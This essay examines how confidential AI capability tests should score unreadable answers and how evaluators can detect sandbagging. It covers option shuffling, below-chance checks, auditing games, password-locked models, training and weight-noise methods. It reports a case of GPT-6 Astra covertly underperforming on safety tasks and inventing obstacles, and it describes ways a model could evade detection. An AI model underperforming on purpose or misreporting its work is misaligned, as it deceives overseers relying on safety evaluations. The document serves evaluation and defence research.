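- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. For instance, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

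The evaluator first works on these problems using practice tasks. In the real test, the evaluator must handle every spurious failure by fixing it and rerunning the task, patching it and continuing, or counting the run as a success. Real failures that remain after a good-faith effort still count as failures. The evaluator can treat a tradeoff as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept whatever remains.

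METR's reasons apply well to confidential tests. People who later use a model may improve it with further training or better prompts, so a score should include abilities that are easy to bring out. METR also mentions that someone may have adjusted a model to fail a particular evaluation while keeping most of the ability.

The guidelines suggest a practical way to recognise spurious failures caused by a model's habits. An attentive non-expert should be able to spot and correct them, and they should recur and mostly point in the same direction. For example, someone who can't multiply could still move 1250 from bold type into a box, but couldn't complete "50 crates × 25 lamps =".

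Truncation is harder to classify because it depends on the cause. If the token limit was set wrongly, that is a bug and the failure is spurious. If the model ran out of tokens because it was checking its work carefully, the failure may reflect a tradeoff. If it ran out because it couldn't solve the problem, the limitation is real. Counting every truncated answer as right would go further than METR's rule.

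METR wrote the rule for evaluators who can read transcripts, and a reviewer is supposed to see a short explanation of each failed run. In an enclave that releases only totals, a program or an approved person inside has to sort the failures. METR acknowledges that the procedure is labour-intensive and that wrongly treating failures as spurious would overstate a model's capabilities. The guide is labelled version 0.1, and METR had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types work in practice. The rule is a sensible proposal, but METR offers no experimental evidence that it makes scores more accurate.

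### What official rules require

Official guidance supports the aim but does not specify a scoring rule. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and the chapter names sandbagging as an example of such deception. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could manage.

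The chapter also requires enough engineering support to inspect results and fix "software bugs or model refusals" that might artificially lower capability estimates. A broken parser is clearly a software bug. A model's own bad formatting is neither a bug nor a refusal, but the general duty to avoid under-elicitation should cover it.

A score-only test doesn't fit this code well. The code asks developers to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including its reasoning and raw outputs where appropriate, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An evaluator who receives only one number from an enclave can't inspect the reasoning or outputs, so the parties would have to build the error checks and recovery methods into the attested program.

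Government institutes give similar advice. The checklist described in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers detecting and fixing egregious failures. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to such tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It allows evaluators to adapt prompts and settings to bring out a model's best performance, but recommends marking every model with the same criteria and graders. Any rule that counts unreadable answers as right should therefore be part of the test from the start and apply to every model, not only to those that look suspicious.

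The same guidance recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For a confidential test, people could score answers to public questions, including many badly formatted answers, and compare their verdicts with the recovery program's.

### When counting failures as right is fair

This rule can penalize honest models. The model in the table has a true ability of 56%, but its 50 format errors raise its score to 60.4%, which is above the threshold. The score of Rabern and colleagues' small Llama would rise from 21.3% to about 60%, although it was only 36.7% before training disrupted the model's answers. A developer whose product was restricted because of such a score would have good reason to dispute it.

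The rule also gives an evaluator who wants a model restricted an incentive to demand a fussy format and collect a mark for every failure. The parties should therefore agree on the format and the grader in advance, and the model should first pass a warm-up test that uses both.

The parties can limit the overstatement with a cap, for example by counting at most 25 unreadable answers in 500 as right and voiding the run if there are more. Formatting could then raise the score by at most five points, so only honest models within five points below the threshold would risk a wrong restriction. The 56% model with 50 format errors would get a void run instead of a failing one, and its developer could fix the formatting before the next attempt. With ten format errors, an ordinary number, it would score about 56.9%.

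The cap must not create a new way to avoid a high score. If answers beyond the cap counted as wrong, the 80% model could get below 60% with 126 failures instead of 101. Voiding the run prevents this, as long as the restrictions stay in place afterward.

A single rerun reduces the overstatement further. The program repeats only the questions with unreadable answers, adding a format reminder and more room to answer, and assumes are correct only the answers that are unreadable again. It should do this automatically for every unreadable answer. METR warns evaluators against using their discretion over reruns to lower a score, and treats a significantly lower score after removing or repeating runs as evidence of gaming. The reruns stay inside the enclave, so they don't expose the secret questions to anyone new.

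The parties should also limit the rule to decisions in which a low score benefits the evaluated party, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release. Without a cap, counting unreadable answers as right would let a developer advertise a score of 100% for a model that never gave a readable answer. One test can serve both purposes if the enclave releases a score that counts unreadable answers as wrong, which the developer can advertise, and another that counts them as right, which the regulator uses.

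With these limits, counting unreadable answers as right seems fair. The developer is usually in the best position to prevent them, since it trains the model and supplies most of the serving software, and this rule gives it a reason to do so. If unreadable answers were counted as wrong, the people who rely on the safety test would bear the consequences.

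## Wrong answers in valid form: what format controls leave open

The format controls don't stop a model from giving a readable wrong answer, such as `\boxed{1520}` on the lamp question. An evaluated party that can no longer gain from unreadable output can switch to such answers and lose the same marks.

Switching from format failures to wrong answers in valid form wouldn't be hard. Models already give such answers in most published sandbagging experiments, usually because they were prompted or trained to. Format controls alone are therefore unlikely to stop a developer who is determined to get a low score.

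### What the controls still achieve

Format controls help honest models most reliably. In the enclave test by Schnabl and colleagues, about a tenth of the answers were unreadable, with no sign that the failures were deliberate. A better prompt, parser or decoding mask would recover the correct answers among them.

The controls also make it harder to lower a score through the serving software. A short length limit or a strict parser can spoil hundreds of answers and look like an ordinary mistake. Changing 1250 to 1520 would require a routine for altering answers, which nobody writes by accident and which a reviewer could recognise. If the evaluator can read the code, the party has to build the underperformance into the model's weights. If customers must receive the same weights, the party also needs something like a password to restore the ability, and training one into a model takes far more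 work than changing a length limit.

Format controls don't catch models that give wrong answers in valid form to questions they can solve. These answers are harder to notice than unreadable outputs, but unlike an empty answer, they may contain information about what the model knows. Evaluators can check which wrong answers the model picks and whether it does better when something irrelevant changes.

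Format controls would push a party that had planned to use format failures toward giving wrong answers, which are a less visible form of sandbagging. But that party could have given wrong answers all along, so the controls only remove one of its options.

### A commercial model that underperformed in valid form

Something close to this has already happened outside the laboratory. According to an OpenAI report quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions during safety research, or reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when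 they were described as capability work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It shrank substantially only when OpenAI also excluded every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests that Astra finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse explicitly. That would be a hidden refusal rather than an attempt to get a low score, but the evaluator would still get a score that was too low.

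OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model, that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so.

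Scores alone were enough to reveal the gap on the matched tasks, so an enclave could run the same kind of comparison. A program would give the model each confidential question twice, once with an introduction that calls it a dangerous-capability test and once with a neutral one. Suppose the model gets 30 questions right only with the neutral introduction and 10 right only with the other. Its score changes by only four points, but chance would produce a split at least this lopsided in only about two tests in a thousand. However, the evaluator has to guess which wording matters, and no introduction will make a question about pathogens look harmless.

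### What a below-chance score would prove

On 500 questions with four options each, guessing earns 125 marks on average. A score of 100 or less would happen by luck only about once in 200 tests. A model that scored much lower would almost certainly be using some information about the right answers to avoid them.

A below-chance score is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence of intent. If a faulty parser shifted every letter by one place, a model that knew the answers would score near zero without intending to. *Below-Chance Blindness* also lists decoding artefacts and exploiting the structure of the options as possible causes. Trick questions are a more serious exception, because a model that doesn't know the answers may also score below chance by consistently choosing the tempting wrong option. The evaluator can check for this by giving the questions to weak models that have no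 reason to underperform.

A sandbagging model rarely needs to score low enough for the check to catch it. A model with a true ability of 80% can stay below a 60% threshold by scoring 299 marks, far above the 125 it would get by guessing.

Checking for below-chance scores is more useful for single subjects, where a model might get nearly every question wrong. With 50 questions in a subject, a model that guessed throughout would get five or fewer right less than 1% of the time. If the evaluator checks ten subjects, though, that model would have about a 7% chance of scoring that low in at least one.

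The three small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* didn't score below chance when told to underperform, but two of them largely ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before on 61–89% of questions, depending on the subject. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a capable model would do if it decided to avoid the right answers.

### Shuffling the options

The follow-up study by Cacioli in April 2026 looked for a different sign, which is whether a model's answers cluster on certain letters. One way to measure this is normalised entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to letter *i*, and there are *n* letters, it is

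−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ) / log *n*

The result is 1 when the model uses every letter equally often and 0 when it always picks the same letter. For Llama-3-8B on ten-option questions, the result fell from 0.972 under normal instructions to 0.681 when the prompt told the model to underperform.

Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before Cacioli rotated the options to give every answer a new letter, and for 49.9% afterwards. It apparently chose E so often because of the letter or its position, regardless of what the option contained.

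On individual questions, Llama picked the same letter again 37.3% of the time and the same content 19.7% of the time. Cacioli had decided in advance that only a same-letter rate above 50% would confirm that the model was following position, so this main test was inconclusive. The conclusion rests instead on the overall distribution of letters, which is good evidence for this model.

Only one model showed this pattern, however. The other two hardly underperformed, losing 1.3 and 2.5 points of accuracy, and their answers stayed evenly spread across the letters. The earlier pilot had found that one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, favoured J when told to underperform, but the follow-up didn't confirm this. Cacioli notes that the rate of false alarms is unknown and that a more sophisticated model could choose wrong answers by content, which would leave no such pattern.

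This check still belongs in a multiple-choice test because moving the options changed the models' honest accuracy by at most 0.65 points. If the 80% model gave all 101 of its deliberate wrong answers as B on a four-option test, it would choose B about 226 times instead of about 125. Chance normally moves that count by only about ten. A model with a true ability of 62% would need only eleven deliberate wrong answers to reach the same score, and the resulting count of about 136 would not stand out.

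When a question has no options to shuffle, like the lamp question, the evaluator has to look for other irregularities in the answers. An experiment at UK AISI shows that this can be unreliable.

### The auditing game

In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, a detecting team received five models and had to work out which were underperforming. Two were, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The team could compare all five with a small model it knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which training was allowed. The percentages below are the team's stated confidence that each model was underperforming.

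| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for an underperforming model and at most 50% for an honest one.

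In the first phase, the team read transcripts with the help of AI agents. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and declared Cedar the only model that should be deployed. One agent accused Baobab of sandbagging partly because its score, 49.9%, was so close to half. Yew was the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing, and it looked suspicious because it was no better than the small model.

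Automated detectors can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether it is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found this in classifiers meant to detect deceptive text. The classifiers caught 89% of sandbagging when different models had written the deceptive and honest texts, but only 2% when one model had written both.

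The auditing team also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that an underperforming model would improve more than an honest one. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, but the team made its only correct call in that phase when an 8-point rise on the hacking challenges pointed to Oak.

Probes did better. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of dishonesty. The probes gave Cedar consistently high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits of speech in honest models, and the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The AI Security Institute still considers methods that look inside a model significantly more promising than methods that use only its outputs.

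Detection is much easier when a model isn't built to avoid it. In a practice round with simpler models, the same exercise produced no false alarms and caught one of two underperforming models outright. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related success at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. An evaluator can therefore expect to catch careless sandbagging more often than the auditing game suggests, but a developer with a strong motive to sandbag might take care to hide it.

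### Training on one correct answer

The team changed its mind about Cedar after training it. For each test, the team trained Cedar repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points.

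Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so the training must also have taught the model something or brought out ability that nobody had hidden. Honest models improved too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on graduate-level science questions and the small reference model gaining 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. So the size of a gain is a poor guide to how much a model was holding back.

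In earlier work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt (2024) also found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover abilities hidden behind a password. Training on one hidden ability could even recover others. But Oak's hacking score hardly moved when Taylor and colleagues trained it on other kinds of task. An evaluator who tests knowledge of pathogens should therefore use demonstrations about pathogens.

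Training on demonstrations requires people who can write them, and Greenblatt warns that it may become unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds theirs. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers, and it often worked in Greenblatt's experiments. But one of the models that Jang and colleagues trained to resist it stayed near random guessing.

Another problem, which Taylor and colleagues point out, is that a model could perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and keep underperforming elsewhere. The training would then reinforce good answers only in situations the model recognises as training. An evaluator can reduce this risk by matching the demonstrations to the confidential questions in subject, template and style. Even so, Cedar and Oak may have been unusually easy to restore, because their underperformance came from direct training rather than from reasoning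 about what a high score would lead to.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be more practical than detecting it. In a threshold test, the evaluator would train a copy of the model and base the decision on the copy's score, without having to decide whether the original was sandbagging. This could be unfair to honest models, because a 10-point gain from training would move a model that scored 56% past the 60% threshold. The parties could correct for this by training several reference models the same way and setting the threshold from their new scores.

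### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection, which Tice and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no demonstrations. They added small random numbers to a model's weights and measured its score again. The noise usually lowers an ordinary model's score. In a sandbagging model, it can disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the model's ability, so the score sometimes rises.

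The early results were encouraging. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the effect on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model prompted to sandbag. The score rose for some sets of random numbers but not for others.

Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. In models prompted to sandbag, this ratio was typically about 2. On the tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed, it averaged 1.09, compared with 1.04 where models were performing well. Individual results varied so much that the two groups overlapped.

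For a model that scores 50%, those averages mean a rise to about 55% or 52%. Some rise is likely anyway, because the best of several noisy results tends to be slightly high by chance. Noise injection may still expose a model that is following a hidden instruction to do badly, but it is poor evidence about a model that was trained to underperform.

### What a confidential test could include

Shuffling the options, checking for below-chance scores and comparing two introductions require only the model's outputs. The evaluator can build these checks into the test program without the evaluated party providing anything more. If the program shuffles the options at random, it can compare how often the model chooses each letter with the same counts from public questions, and release only a yes or no.

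Noise injection and training require access to the weights, so the owner has to consent. Both could run inside the enclave, where the weights already are. The attested program would first confirm that the original weights match their hash, then change a copy, test it and delete it. Neither the changed copy nor the evaluator's demonstrations would have to leave the enclave.

Adding noise is easier to agree on than training, because the program only has to alter some numbers and rerun the questions. It takes many runs, though, and each released score would leak more about the questions, so the program should release only the highest. Training needs more memory than answering questions does, and the party's serving software probably can't do it. The owner would also have to supply training code, or show a neutral organisation enough of the model's design for it to write the code.

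An owner may reasonably object to that much disclosure. The evaluator would then have to rely on output checks, which can expose crude sandbagging but would probably miss a model like Cedar. To compensate, the agreement could require a larger safety margin, for example clearing a model only if it scores at least ten points below the threshold. An owner who wanted the model judged against the threshold itself would have to allow the training.
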